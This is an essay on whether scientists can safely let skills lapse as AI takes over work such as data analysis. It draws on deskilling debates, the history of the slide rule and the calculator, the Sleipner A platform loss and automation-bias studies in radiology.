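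When the AI is good at a task, the argument for letting the skill go depends on people knowing that it is good, and on its staying good. Chen Xiaole's example of screening marine proteins meets these conditions fairly well, because laboratory tests showed how well the screening had worked. The bird analysis doesn't, because an agent that has handled a hundred surveys correctly may fail on the next one if the volunteers used blanks differently. The agent may also be excellent at fitting models and poor at finding out what a blank means, so a single rating of its skill at data analysis wouldn't be useful.

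A small error rate can also do more damage than it seems to. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) observed that 98% is an excellent score on a test, but a rocket with faults in 2% of its systems will fail. If an analysis involves twenty decisions and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all twenty right in about 67% of analyses (0.98²⁰). About a third of the analyses would therefore contain at least one wrong decision, though not every wrong decision would change the conclusion.

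Cordasco could reply that an AI whose reliability is unknown doesn't count as good. But then people still need the skill, and his argument again relies on assessment to preserve it. He also assumes that people need a skill only if the AI is bad at the task. The invented reviewer in the earlier example was eight times as likely as the AI to miss an error, yet she caught 300 of the 500 errors it had missed. Real people may catch far fewer, but whether human reviewers are worth having doesn't depend only on how good the AI is. His dilemma is most convincing for tasks whose results somebody will soon test anyway.

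### Early learning and emergencies

One of Cordasco's two exceptions to his own argument is for a few early stages of education, which he would protect from AI. Some habits form most easily early on, and a student who hands everything to a machine from the start may never form them. He doesn't say how to identify these stages, and in science they could take up a lot of time, because a doctoral student may be an experienced reader and writer but a complete beginner at analysing field data.

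His other exception is for emergencies in which people need a skill faster than they could learn it. Society already trains some surgeons to operate when the equipment fails, and pilots to fly when the automation stops. Cordasco would keep such skills in the few people who will need them, since it would be impossible and pointless for everyone to keep every skill. In all other cases he would encourage offloading, and he thinks anyone who wants to keep a skill from being offloaded should have to show that it is worth protecting.

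The emergency exception covers the modest reserve in Gan and Gan's model, but not AI failures that go unnoticed. Cordasco's rule also places the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a skill. Hardly anyone has measured which skills catch errors in science, so most skills would lapse by default, including any that later turned out to be needed.

### Nobody can do everything

Scientists already depend on much work that they could not do themselves. Nobody expects an ecologist, for example, to grind the lenses of her binoculars. Jones contrasts the Wright brothers' aircraft, the work of two people, with a modern airliner, whose jet engines alone take thirty PhD disciplines to design and manufacture. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, gives other examples in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (The Atlantic, 2025). The philosopher Hilary Putnam could talk about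 elms without being able to tell one from a beech, because botanists and gardeners could. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he used other mathematicians' results that he had not rederived himself.

A defender of the moving-up view can therefore describe AI as one more specialist. But Putnam's argument relied on some people being able to recognise an elm. An ecologist who doesn't understand a statistical method can ask someone who does. If all ecologists and statisticians handed analysis to agents, in time there would be nobody left to ask. The division of labour is a good reason for most people to give up a skill, but not for everyone to do so at once.

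Appiah accepts this limit. He argues that reserve skills often "just need to exist somewhere in the system". He mentions the US Naval Academy, which resumed teaching basic celestial navigation because an enemy might jam GPS.

A few experts may well be enough during an outage, since a laboratory can call them. They are less useful against errors that nobody suspects, because someone with the skill has to look at the analysis that contains the error. If one ecologist in twenty can still read analysis code, and each checks as many papers as an average ecologist writes, about one paper in twenty gets checked. A field that relied on a few experts to catch errors would have to pay them to do a lot of checking, or send them the papers in which a mistake would do the most harm.

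### Harmless and harmful losses

Appiah thinks most deskilling is benign in the long run. Telegraph operators, for example, stopped needing Morse code when the lines disappeared. A neuroscientist he knows uses a language model for the routine parts of grant proposals and doesn't mind if his grant-writing gets worse, because he regards it as a performance for funders rather than science. Deskilling can also let more people into an occupation. Scientists who struggle with English can use a chatbot to draft the statements that ethics boards require.

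Appiah calls deskilling erosive when over-reliance on tools steadily weakens basic mental or perceptual abilities and brings no compensating gain. The abilities lost may be ones that people seldom use but badly need when something goes wrong. He is most troubled by what he calls constitutive deskilling, the loss of capacities that he thinks make us human, such as judgement, imagination and empathy. People use these every day, so he expects their loss to show up as shallower conversation and ready-made phrases, without a spectacular failure to draw attention to it.

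Benign deskilling can be hard to tell from erosive deskilling in advance, because the difference depends partly on whether the gain makes up for the loss. Appiah weighs the Polish endoscopists' loss of skill against a study that pooled data from 24,000 patients and found that AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20%. He concludes that patients are better off, even if their doctors have become slightly less skilled.

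In a rough calculation, if AI raised the endoscopists' original detection rate of 28.4% by a fifth, they would detect growths in about 34% of procedures with it and, once their own skill had faded, 22.4% without it. Patients as a group would be better off as long as the AI was available for more than about 51% of procedures. This calculation combines two studies of different doctors and assumes that the benefit of AI lasts after the doctors' skill has faded. Even so, a tool that works nearly all the time could considerably weaken its users' skills and still leave patients better off.

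Appiah does not conclude that people who work with an AI can be incompetent. He describes an experiment in which people were better than an AI at telling apart similar species of wrens and woodpeckers, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. The AI was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people working with it did worse than the AI alone because they overruled it too often. So a person with the relevant skill can improve on a good AI's results, but a person without it can make them worse.

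There is less evidence about constitutive deskilling. A review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accepts that offloading to AI could impair specific skills, but finds it much less clear that it will erode basic cognitive abilities, which seem to resist substantial change. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears a general decline in thinking, but less so for a supervisor who wants his student to develop scientific judgement, because a person can have an excellent memory and still not recognise a suspicious bird count.

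### What it costs to keep a skill

Time spent keeping up an old skill is time not spent learning something new, and scientists have more to learn than they used to. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005 working paper, final journal version 2009), Jones starts from the fact that every innovator is born knowing nothing. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for innovation, or learn a narrower field, which makes them more dependent on teams.

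In Jones's model, the cost of an education depends on two quantities:

cost of education = (breadth × depth)^ε

Breadth is the share of all fields that a person learns, depth is how much there is to know in each, and ε is a positive number that sets how fast the education required rises. If depth grows by 25% and a person can get no more education than before, her breadth has to fall by 20%, since 1/1.25 = 0.8.

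Jones found the ages of 55,000 inventors and compared this model with patent records. Inventors' age at first innovation was rising by 0.6 years per decade, his measure of specialisation by 6% per decade, and the size of American teams by 17% per decade. In a separate comparison, great inventors and Nobel Prize winners were on average six years older when they made their great innovations at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

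A doctoral student who spent half a day of each five-day week practising analysis without AI would spend six months on it over a five-year doctorate. At the rate Jones measured, it took inventors more than eight years to fall six months behind their predecessors. If she continued for thirty years, the practice would take three years of her career, and her field would need to get something substantial in return. If only one scientist in ten did this, practice would take up 1% of the field's working time instead of 10%, which is another advantage of a small reserve. This estimate treats all the practice as lost time, but some of it might teach her things about her data that she would have needed to learn anyway.

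Dropping old knowledge can lighten the burden. *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against Jones that discoveries often replace earlier knowledge. Astronomers who wanted to improve on Copernicus's circular orbits needed ellipses, but could forget Ptolemy's elaborate system of circles upon circles. Jones's model allows for this, since depth can fall when new ideas replace or simplify old ones. But AI agents have not replaced statistics the way ellipses replaced Ptolemy's circles. The agent in the bird example fits the same kind of model the supervisor would have fitted, and the model can go wrong in the same ways. The student can now get a result without learning the method it depends on.

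If AI were already lightening the burden, one might expect scientists to work more broadly or in smaller teams. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) looks for signs of broadening in 47,959 articles from six fields. It estimates that teams grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022, while the topics within a single paper moved slightly closer together. It finds no systematic departure from these trends after 2022, when chatbots became widely available. Papers also tended to get more citations when their authors had published more in the same subfield. An increase of one standard deviation in this experience was associated with a field-adjusted citation score about 8% higher, while breadth of experience made no clear difference.

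Expertise in a subject therefore seems to have helped, at least for the papers up to 2022 that the citation analysis covers. But this doesn't show that being able to work without AI helped. A defender of the moving-up view could take the result as a reason to spend less time writing code and more time studying birds. The data also end in 2025, which is too early to show much about agents.

AI may eventually help people move between fields. Jones describes research by Hill and colleagues, who found that papers tend to have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI system trained on the literature of every field could guide an ecologist through unfamiliar chemistry. But Jones warns that an AI's mistakes are especially hard to check outside a person's expertise, so the ecologist would get the most help in the areas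 where she was least able to judge it.

AI's help could also slow innovation. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model an AI that condenses existing knowledge for people to build on. This saves them effort but may filter out information that later proves valuable. In their model, AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but between these extremes, faster progress in AI can slow innovation.

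### Moving up to orchestration

In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect automation to move scientists from carrying out research to orchestrating it. Scientists could spend the time they save deciding which problems matter, setting limits on what AI agents may do, overseeing the agents' work and taking responsibility for it.

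One argument for letting skills go is that as agents make hypotheses very easy to produce, the difficulty shifts to testing them in the physical world. Computers can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make the crystals and measure them. In medicine, finding a promising molecule may be only the start of a decade of trials. A scientist who chooses well among a thousand candidates could therefore save far more time and money than one who can analyse a single dataset by hand.

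Some workers have moved up in this way before. Appiah describes the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff's visits to American pulp mills in the 1980s, when computers were taking over the controls. Operators who used to judge the pulp by touch now watched numbers on screens. Some used the time to anticipate problems, and one told her that "just thinking" had become part of his job. But these operators had years of hands-on experience, much like the former manual operators Bainbridge worried about, so their success is little evidence of how people who start in the control room would do.

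Tomašev and colleagues raise the same difficulty with their own proposal. Orchestration requires a continued supply of expert scientists, who become experts by working on hard problems themselves. They note that few trained researchers reach the top level, and that research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, is hard to teach. They ask where this deep expertise will come from and don't claim to have an answer. They also expect that, if AI speeds up discovery enough, each scientist will be able to engage closely with only a small part of the new work in her own field.

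A case from accounting helps show what orchestrators need to know. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue-analysis system in Power BI, a program she had never used. She had ChatGPT write the code and teach her the steps, and she checked the results against her spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed when the results covered a whole financial year instead of the days she had asked for. She never learned to program in the ordinary sense. Other professionals in a WhatsApp group also helped her, including a financial controller in Mexico City who showed her how to structure her data.

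Both sides could cite Maya. She did higher-level work without mastering the programming beneath it, as the moving-up view predicts, but she also relied on fifteen years of accounting, which she had learned without AI. Her knowledge of the business protected her, and that was not the skill the AI was supplying. The same may be true of the supervisor, who noticed the blank cells because he had spent summers entering field data. If so, his student might learn more about checking from a season of counting birds than from a year of writing her own code. But Maya could compare her results with reliable totals, and scientists often have no such check when a result is new. Her case is also a single success, from a project that one of the authors led.

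Defenders of the insurance view reply that higher-level skills may depend on lower-level ones. People who have never analysed data might be unable to tell good analyses from bad, however much they practise directing agents. Cordasco disagrees, because he regards judging work as a separate skill from producing it. He thinks students can learn to judge work by assessing what the machine produces and having someone correct their assessments. If he is right, people could still become experts without doing the work that used to train them.

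Rousse and Scapini want to keep some of that work. They point to studies suggesting that employment has fallen most among junior staff in occupations exposed to AI, though researchers still dispute the cause. They propose an apprenticeship in which a novice accountant does some reconciliations by hand. She would also compare AI output with known examples, practise diagnosing its failures, and hear from an experienced colleague why a particular answer is or isn't good enough. They call the proposal exploratory and don't say how many reconciliations would be enough.

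## What was lost when the slide rule gave way to the calculator?

Using a slide rule took more than one skill, and the calculator did not replace all of them. People who think scientists can safely let old skills go often point to the slide rule, which engineers gave up within about ten years and hardly anyone wants back. According to *INPUT OUTPUT*, a history on a slide rule museum's website, every mathematics and engineering student had a slide rule by 1970, and by 1980 calculators and personal computers had replaced it. Cordasco appeals to the same period in remarking that nobody misses long division.

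### How a slide rule multiplies

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. It depends on logarithms: the logarithm of a number is the power of 10 that equals it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2. Adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product:

log(a × b) = log a + log b

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is much easier, so they saved a great deal of work even when people had to look them up in printed tables. The magazine ACM Ubiquity quotes the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote that the method "doubles the life of the astronomer". The slide rule made the tables unnecessary for most purposes.

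A slide rule's main scale runs from 1 to 10, and each number's distance from the left end is proportional to its logarithm. On a scale 25 cm long, 2.4 is 9.5 cm from the end. To multiply 2.4 by 3.5, the user moves a second, sliding scale until its 1 lines up with 2.4 on the fixed one. She then finds 3.5 on the sliding scale, 13.6 cm further along, and reads the answer, 8.4, beside it on the fixed scale.

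25 × log 2.4 + 25 × log 3.5 = 9.5 + 13.6 = 23.1 = 25 × log 8.4

The answer is good to about three digits. At that end of the scale, 8.40 and 8.41 are 0.13 mm apart, about the smallest gap a person can see. She would need a rule ten times as long to gain one more digit.

A slide rule doesn't show where the decimal point goes. The user sets the scales the same way for 24 × 35, 240 × 0.035 and 2,400 × 3,500, and reads 8.4 each time, although the answers are 840, 8.4 and 8,400,000. She has to work out the size of the answer herself, usually by rounding. Since 24 × 35 is roughly 20 × 40, or 800, the answer must be 840.

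Slide rule users had to keep track of the decimal place in their heads, and they did not necessarily enjoy it. Henry Hanson, an engineer who graduated in 1966, lists this among the problems with slide rules in *Slip sliding away*, a University of Minnesota collection of engineers' memories. His slide rule had cost $25. The HP-35, a pocket calculator that came out in the early 1970s, cost about $400, and he still thought it "the best thing since sliced bread". It gave more digits and put the decimal point in the right place, which removed a common source of mistakes but also the need to estimate the size of every answer.

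### What happened to children who used calculators

When calculators reached schools, many people feared that children would stop learning arithmetic. Researchers tested this fear unusually thoroughly. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 research reports on American schoolchildren, which gave 529 measurements of how calculators affected achievement and attitudes. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results in a journal two years later.

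In tests taken without calculators, children of average ability who had used calculators in class did better at both paper-and-pencil arithmetic and problem solving than those who had not. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to damage basic skills. Using calculators in class made no difference to the scores of children of high or low ability.

When the tests allowed calculators, children of low and average ability who had used them in class did better in both arithmetic and problem solving, while high-ability children did better only in problem solving. Calculators had no significant effect on how well children understood mathematical concepts.

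Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54 studies, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. Children's skills improved when calculators were part of both lessons and tests. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no harm overall.

These results support the moving-up view, but the children in Hembree's studies had used calculators alongside traditional teaching, so they were still learning to do arithmetic on paper. The studies show that a child can usually use a tool while learning the skill it replaces, but not what happens to a child who never learns the skill, which is the risk for the student with the bird counts.

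Later advice to teachers keeps this condition. *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, a research summary from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, concludes that calculators help rather than hinder if children also learn mental methods. It recommends that primary school children use them regularly but not every day. The Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice* quotes the 2018 review behind this advice, which rated the evidence as strong and added that children taught this way are likely to use calculators less often and better. In the United States, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics takes a similar position in *Calculator Use in Elementary Grades* (2015), which supports calculators as an aid "without replacing the need for other calculation methods".

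In the Foundation's example, children should work out that 4271.3 × 289.6 is roughly 4,000 × 300, or 1,200,000, before they use a calculator. If the calculator then displays about 123,000, they should realise that they have pressed a wrong key. Slide rule users had to make this estimate to get an answer at all, but calculator users can skip it, so teachers now have to teach the habit on purpose.

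### The calculator that lied

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether university students notice when a calculator is wrong. In three experiments, they told 482 students they were trying out a tutoring program and gave them an on-screen calculator. The researchers programmed it to get certain answers wrong for 362 of the students and left it working properly for the other 120. They counted a student as suspicious of an answer if the student re-entered the whole calculation, or ignored the display and entered the right answer.

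In the first experiment, the calculator added 15% to two of its six answers. It gave 1994 − 1942 as 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of 563.83. Only 20 of the 94 students who used it for the first of these questions were suspicious of the answer, and only 8 of the 109 who used it for the second. When the researchers asked for comments at the end, 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator said they had distrusted it.

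In the second experiment, the researchers made the errors much larger. The calculator now added 120% to the right answer, so a student who subtracted to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in the 1940s got an answer well over 100. This time 53 of 87 students were suspicious of the subtraction, but still only 16 of 110 were suspicious of the division. The calculator also gave some answers that broke basic rules of arithmetic. It gave a negative answer for −9 × −7, and 42 of 72 students were suspicious. It gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although half of 0.9 can't be more than 0.9, and only 26 of 99 were suspicious.

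In all three experiments, students with better numeracy were more likely to notice the errors. In the second, each extra point on a 28-question test raised a student's odds of becoming suspicious by about 13%. Numerate students used the calculator as readily as everyone else, but they still knew enough to doubt a bad answer. Defenders of the moving-up view hope scientists will use AI in roughly the same way.

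Putting the question in familiar terms also helped. In the second experiment, the odds of suspicion were about eight times as high for students who read about a grandmother's age or a tuition bill as for those who saw only the numbers. This made no clear difference in the first experiment, where the errors were smaller. LaCour and colleagues think people rarely check an answer deliberately, and more often notice something odd about it because it conflicts with what they know. A 114-year-old grandmother in a textbook problem seems odd in a way that the number 114 alone does not. The supervisor noticed the blank cells in much the same way, because he knew how volunteers fill in a form.

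This may also explain why offering a prize did not help. In the third experiment, the researchers offered students who scored in the top 15% a chance to win a $5 gift card. These students did better on the numeracy questions than those in the earlier experiments, so they were probably trying harder, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator. Someone who sees nothing odd about an answer has no reason to put extra effort into checking it. Still, the prize was small, and a scientist whose reputation depends on a result might check more carefully.

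The habit of estimating would have caught only some of these errors. Someone who rounded 6,766 ÷ 12 to 7,000 ÷ 10 would expect about 700 and have no reason to doubt 648, but would probably question an answer above 1,200. Rough estimates are good for finding a lost zero or a doubled number, but not an error of 15%.

The experiments also don't show that calculators made the students careless. Showing that would require comparing them with similar people who grew up without calculators, which LaCour and colleagues consider practically impossible now. They mention newer studies that link calculator use to weaker mathematics, but children who find arithmetic hard may use calculators more.

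The researchers also asked students to work out −5.25², which is negative because the minus sign applies after the squaring. In the second experiment, 7 of the 120 students got it right. Most students correctly used the calculator to multiply 5.25 by itself, but nearly all of them then gave a positive answer because they thought the minus sign had been squared too. More reliable calculators can't prevent this kind of mistake, since the arithmetic was already right.

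### The loss of Sleipner A

The sinking of Sleipner A, a gas platform being built for the North Sea, shows what can happen when people rely on a computer's numbers. Its huge concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord on 23 August 1991, before workers had fitted the deck.

*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the design and the accident. The Norwegian engineering firm that designed the platform had hired Collins and Vecchio, of the University of Toronto, to help explain the failure. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to carry the deck. The walls of adjoining cells enclosed small triangular spaces called tricells. These were open at the top, so they filled with water when the builders lowered the base, and their walls had to withstand the pressure.

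Engineers can't make such walls very thick for safety, because the structure has to float. They therefore accept smaller safety margins than they would on land and depend on accurate calculations. In this case they specified outer walls of 490 mm rather than 500 mm, which suggests how accurate they believed their calculations were.

To fit the deck, the builders had to sink the base about 20 metres deeper than it would sit in use. They were about 5 metres short of the planned depth when a tricell wall failed. Workers heard a loud bang, then water rushing in, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), a report on the investigation by Statoil, the platform's operator. The pumps couldn't keep up, and the base sank within 18 minutes. The cells imploded on the way down, leaving a pile of rubble on the seabed. The base had cost $180 million,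 and the total loss was about $700 million.

The designers had used finite element analysis, a method in which a computer divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces on each. They divided the base into about 23,000 pieces. At the tricell walls, the division gave a poor approximation, and the program calculated shear forces that were only 53% of the true values. (A shear force pushes neighbouring parts of a wall in opposite directions, so that one tends to slide past the other.)

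The designers' second mistake was to overestimate how much shear the walls could take. Their method overstated how much compression strengthens concrete, so they underestimated how much steel the walls needed. The wall that failed broke just above where its stirrups ended. Stirrups are steel links that run through a wall and help it resist shear. Steel bars with a plate at each end crossed the corner of the tricell, but they were too short to make up for the missing stirrups.

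Collins and colleagues express the wall's strength as the depth of water it could hold back. Their figures show how far the design was from what it needed to be.

| Strength of the tricell wall | Depth of water |
|---|---|
| Failure predicted afterwards by the Toronto computer model | 62 m |
| Actual failure | about 65 m |
| Pressure the wall had to withstand | 70 m |
| Estimated strength with more stirrups or longer bars | about 82–85 m |
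| Strength required for the intended safety margin | 105 m |
| Failure predicted by the Norwegian design code | 120 m |

The base would probably have survived that day if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall or the bars had been about half a metre longer, but it would still have fallen short of the intended safety margin.

The engineers had checked some of the work by hand. The software tested several thousand places on the structure under several hundred combinations of loads and picked out the critical ones for people to examine. But it had underestimated the force on the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so it didn't list them as critical. The engineers' checks were therefore not independent of the software, which had selected what they looked at. A scientist who checks only the passages that an AI reviewer has flagged has the same problem.

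Statoil's investigators also found that the designers did few independent checks of the computer's results. The investigators thought the contractors' own controls should have revealed the mistakes. Collins and colleagues note that the project's expensive and very formal quality assurance did not catch the mistakes either.

### Redesigning the platform by hand

Delay was costing perhaps $1 million a day in lost gas production, and finding and fixing all the software's faults would take a long time. Instead of waiting, the designers went back to methods from the days of the slide rule, which engineers had used for the first platforms of this type about twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base by hand and the builders had finished most of it. The new base received its deck on 29 April 1993, twenty months after the accident, while the first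 had taken about three years to design and build.

This is a rare case in which a reserve skill saved a great deal of time and money, but such a reserve can exist by luck. Only twenty years had passed since the change, so engineers who had worked on the early platforms could still be in practice, or at least alive to ask. If the software had failed forty years after the change, the firm might have found the old drawings but nobody who could repeat the calculations. The old methods also had drawbacks, as the second design was reportedly less refined and somewhat more expensive to build.

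Collins and colleagues advise engineers always to do "relatively simple hand calculations", however complex the structure or sophisticated the software. They think these calculations check the computer's results and help engineers understand which parts of a design matter most. The program was wrong about the shear by nearly a factor of two, an error large enough for a simple calculation to reveal.

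But calculating the force by hand might not have saved the base. An engineer who got the force right could still have looked up the wall's strength in the Norwegian code, which predicted that the wall would hold until 120 metres, above the required 105. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. An engineer using the code would have relied on the same faulty reference as the computer, and so would not have been an independent check on the wall's strength.

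Better software could also have caught the mistake. The Toronto program predicted the failure almost exactly on its first run, using a theory of reinforced concrete that its developers had built from laboratory experiments. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997), a paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, divides its lessons fairly evenly between people and tools. It recommends that engineering courses put more emphasis on a basic understanding of how structures carry loads, and that commercial software calculate forces more robustly and warn users when errors are likely.

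Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* argues more broadly against relying on analytical tools, on the grounds that good design still requires an intuitive feel that comes from experience. It blames inexperience or overconfidence for a series of disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. But a list of disasters from the computer age can't show that engineers used to do better. Experienced engineers with slide rules designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in the wind in 1940.

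### Which skill mattered?

Using a slide rule and estimating an answer were separate skills that people happened to practise together. Nobody needs to line up two scales now that calculators are faster and more accurate. The engineers who redesigned Sleipner needed the methods of the slide rule era, but they could have done the arithmetic on a pocket calculator.

Estimating is different, because a calculator can't detect that its user has typed the wrong number or chosen the wrong operation. Someone has to know roughly what the answer should be. This makes estimating a good candidate for a load-bearing skill, although in some settings another check is enough. A clerk can enter the figures twice, and an engineer can run a second program that works on different principles. But entering the same figures again won't catch a mistake in choosing what to calculate.

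The calculator's history suggests looking at what else people practised while doing the work that a tool has taken over. Slide rule users practised estimating as an unplanned side effect of their work. When the slide rule went, schools could keep this useful part by asking children to estimate first, with much less effort than teaching everyone to use a slide rule. The history doesn't support keeping all of an occupation's old skills just in case.

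In the bird analysis, estimating would have been useful even to a supervisor who couldn't read the code. Two hundred sites with one count a year for twenty years should give 4,000 counts. If the agent's paper reports a model fitted to 3,100, the supervisor can ask what happened to the other 900. To notice the gap, he needs to know what the survey contains and have the habit of working out what to expect. He couldn't learn from the estimate that a blank meant zero birds, and would still need his summers in the field or a volunteer to ask.

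### Does AI resemble the calculator?

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) argues that calculators were safe for two reasons. Students learned the basics before using a calculator for them, and the calculator could do only one part of the work. It could multiply, but it couldn't set up a model, construct a proof or explain a result, so students still had to learn to do these things themselves.

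The school studies mostly fit the idea that the basics should come first. Children who learned arithmetic alongside the calculator generally came to no harm, and the one bad result was in a year when many were still learning arithmetic. But Hembree found no such damage in Grade 3, when children know even less, and had few studies of earlier grades.

Osano thinks AI can still meet this condition because teachers can make students learn the basics before they delegate, but that depends on teachers doing so. The supervisor learned data analysis before he had an agent, but his student may not have. Osano cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand secondary school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved their work during practice but lowered their scores on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower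 scores. In Hembree's analysis, by contrast, practising with calculators improved average pupils' later work without them. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the calculator results may not carry over to AI.

Osano thinks AI does not meet the other condition, because it can produce plausible work at every layer, from the arithmetic to the choice of model and the explanation of the result. The student with the bird counts could ask an agent for all three. People who used calculators had to keep learning the higher-level work because calculators couldn't do it, and AI has no such limit.

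Osano adds that a calculator is reliable at what it does and gives no answer to anything else, while AI can be confidently wrong without showing where its competence ends. LaCour's faulty calculator is therefore more like AI than an ordinary calculator is. It was right most of the time, and its wrong answers looked just like the right ones. Most students accepted the wrong answers unless the error was enormous, and many accepted even the enormous errors.

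Sleipner shows that Osano's two conditions are not enough. The designers were professional engineers, so they had presumably learned the basics, and their finite element program did one limited job. They still lost the platform because the program gave a wrong number that looked like all the others. A narrow tool is safe to rely on only if people can tell when it is wrong, or if its errors are rare enough to tolerate.

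A laboratory can set rules that restore some of the calculator's limits. It could require the student to decide for herself what each column means, which records to exclude and roughly what result she expects before letting the agent write the code. She would have to accept working more slowly than students who let the agent do everything. Calculator users never needed this restraint because a pocket calculator couldn't do the rest of their work.

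## Can people check work they could not have produced?

Defenders of the insurance view fear that if the student lets an agent do all her data analysis, she will never learn to check it. Cordasco, however, regards judging work as a separate skill from producing it. If he is wrong, people who hand their work to AI will eventually lose the ability to check it.

He points out that plenty of football coaches were mediocre players, and that a good editor can explain what is wrong with a novel she could never have written. He accepts that people learn to judge partly by producing, since a student who works out her own proof has to judge each step. But he thinks she could also learn to judge by reading other people's proofs, as long as someone makes her assess them and corrects her mistakes.

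His examples don't quite show this. A mediocre player has still played a lot of football, and a coach finds out every week whether his judgement was good. If the student has never analysed data and nobody yet knows the right answer, she has neither that experience nor that feedback.

### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Osano argues that the answer depends on the kind of check. Some checks are bounded, which means that a person can confirm an answer without reconstructing the work behind it. Finding an antiderivative is a good example. An antiderivative of a function is a second function whose derivative, or rate of change, is the first. Suppose an AI gives x sin x + cos x as an antiderivative of x cos x. To find this, a student would normally use integration by parts, a technique that takes some practice. To check it, she only has to differentiate:

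d/dx (x sin x + cos x) = sin x + x cos x − sin x = x cos x

If the AI had written x sin x − cos x, differentiating it would have given x cos x + 2 sin x, and she would have known the answer was wrong. She could catch this error without having learned to integrate by parts.

Other checks are unbounded. Osano's example is deciding whether a population grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, or logistically, with growth that slows as the population approaches a limit. Suppose 100 birds settle on an island, and an AI offers two formulas for their number after t years:

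exponential: 100 × 1.19^t

logistic: 1,000 / (1 + 9e^(−0.2t))

The two formulas agree to within one bird for the first three years. After twenty years, the exponential formula predicts 3,243 birds and the logistic one 858. The student can easily confirm that the AI did the arithmetic correctly, but she can't choose between the formulas from that or from three years of counts. She needs to know something about the island, such as whether the birds will run out of nest sites.

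Osano thinks checks like this take about as much skill as doing the work, and often more, because a plausible mistake is easier to avoid than to spot. The tasks where AI is most useful, such as research-level arguments and unfamiliar modelling problems, tend to have no bounded check. If students hand these tasks to AI, they may never learn to check the results. Osano calls this the "verification instability" and proposes that students delegate only what they can verify themselves.

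However, doing a piece of work takes several skills, and checking it may require only one of them. An ecologist who knows that the island has few nest sites could reject the exponential formula without being able to fit either curve. Osano also does not claim that unaided work is the only way to learn to verify, and leaves open whether AI could support the same learning in another way. Osano and Cordasco therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both think people have to learn to judge, but they differ over how much unaided work this takes.

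Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) go further than Osano. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, they argue that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading completed proofs, because the ability comes from attempting, failing and revising. Research on teaching gives this only partial support. Osano describes one school of thought, which holds that beginners learn best from worked examples, provided they explain the steps to themselves and then solve problems on their own. A rival school has found that students learn more if they struggle with a problem and fail before anyone explains it. Cash and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that people can improve by using an AI's output as an example to imitate. People can evidently learn something from finished work, though in both schools they also have to do some of the work themselves.

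These findings are mostly about learning to do a task, and there is less evidence about learning to find faults in the result. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden in which undergraduates were poor at judging whether an argument proved a theorem. They tended to rely on surface features, such as format and symbols, instead of the logic. This suggests that people have to learn to judge proofs, but not that writing proofs is the best way to learn it. Researchers do believe that expertise matters. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 papers on using language models in research, and the competency that came up most often was subject expertise combined with oversight of the AI's output. But the review counts how often papers describe a skill as necessary, and doesn't measure who catches more errors.

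### Radiologists and wrong advice

The most direct evidence comes from radiology, where researchers can deliberately give people wrong AI advice and see who accepts it. Radiologists learn by reading images themselves, the same task the AI does, so their experience is a reasonable measure of how well they can read images without it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported an early experiment of this kind. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

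| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though even they got more than half of the ratings wrong. When the suggestions were right, experience made hardly any difference, so a hospital with a reliable AI could conclude from its results that it no longer needed experienced radiologists.

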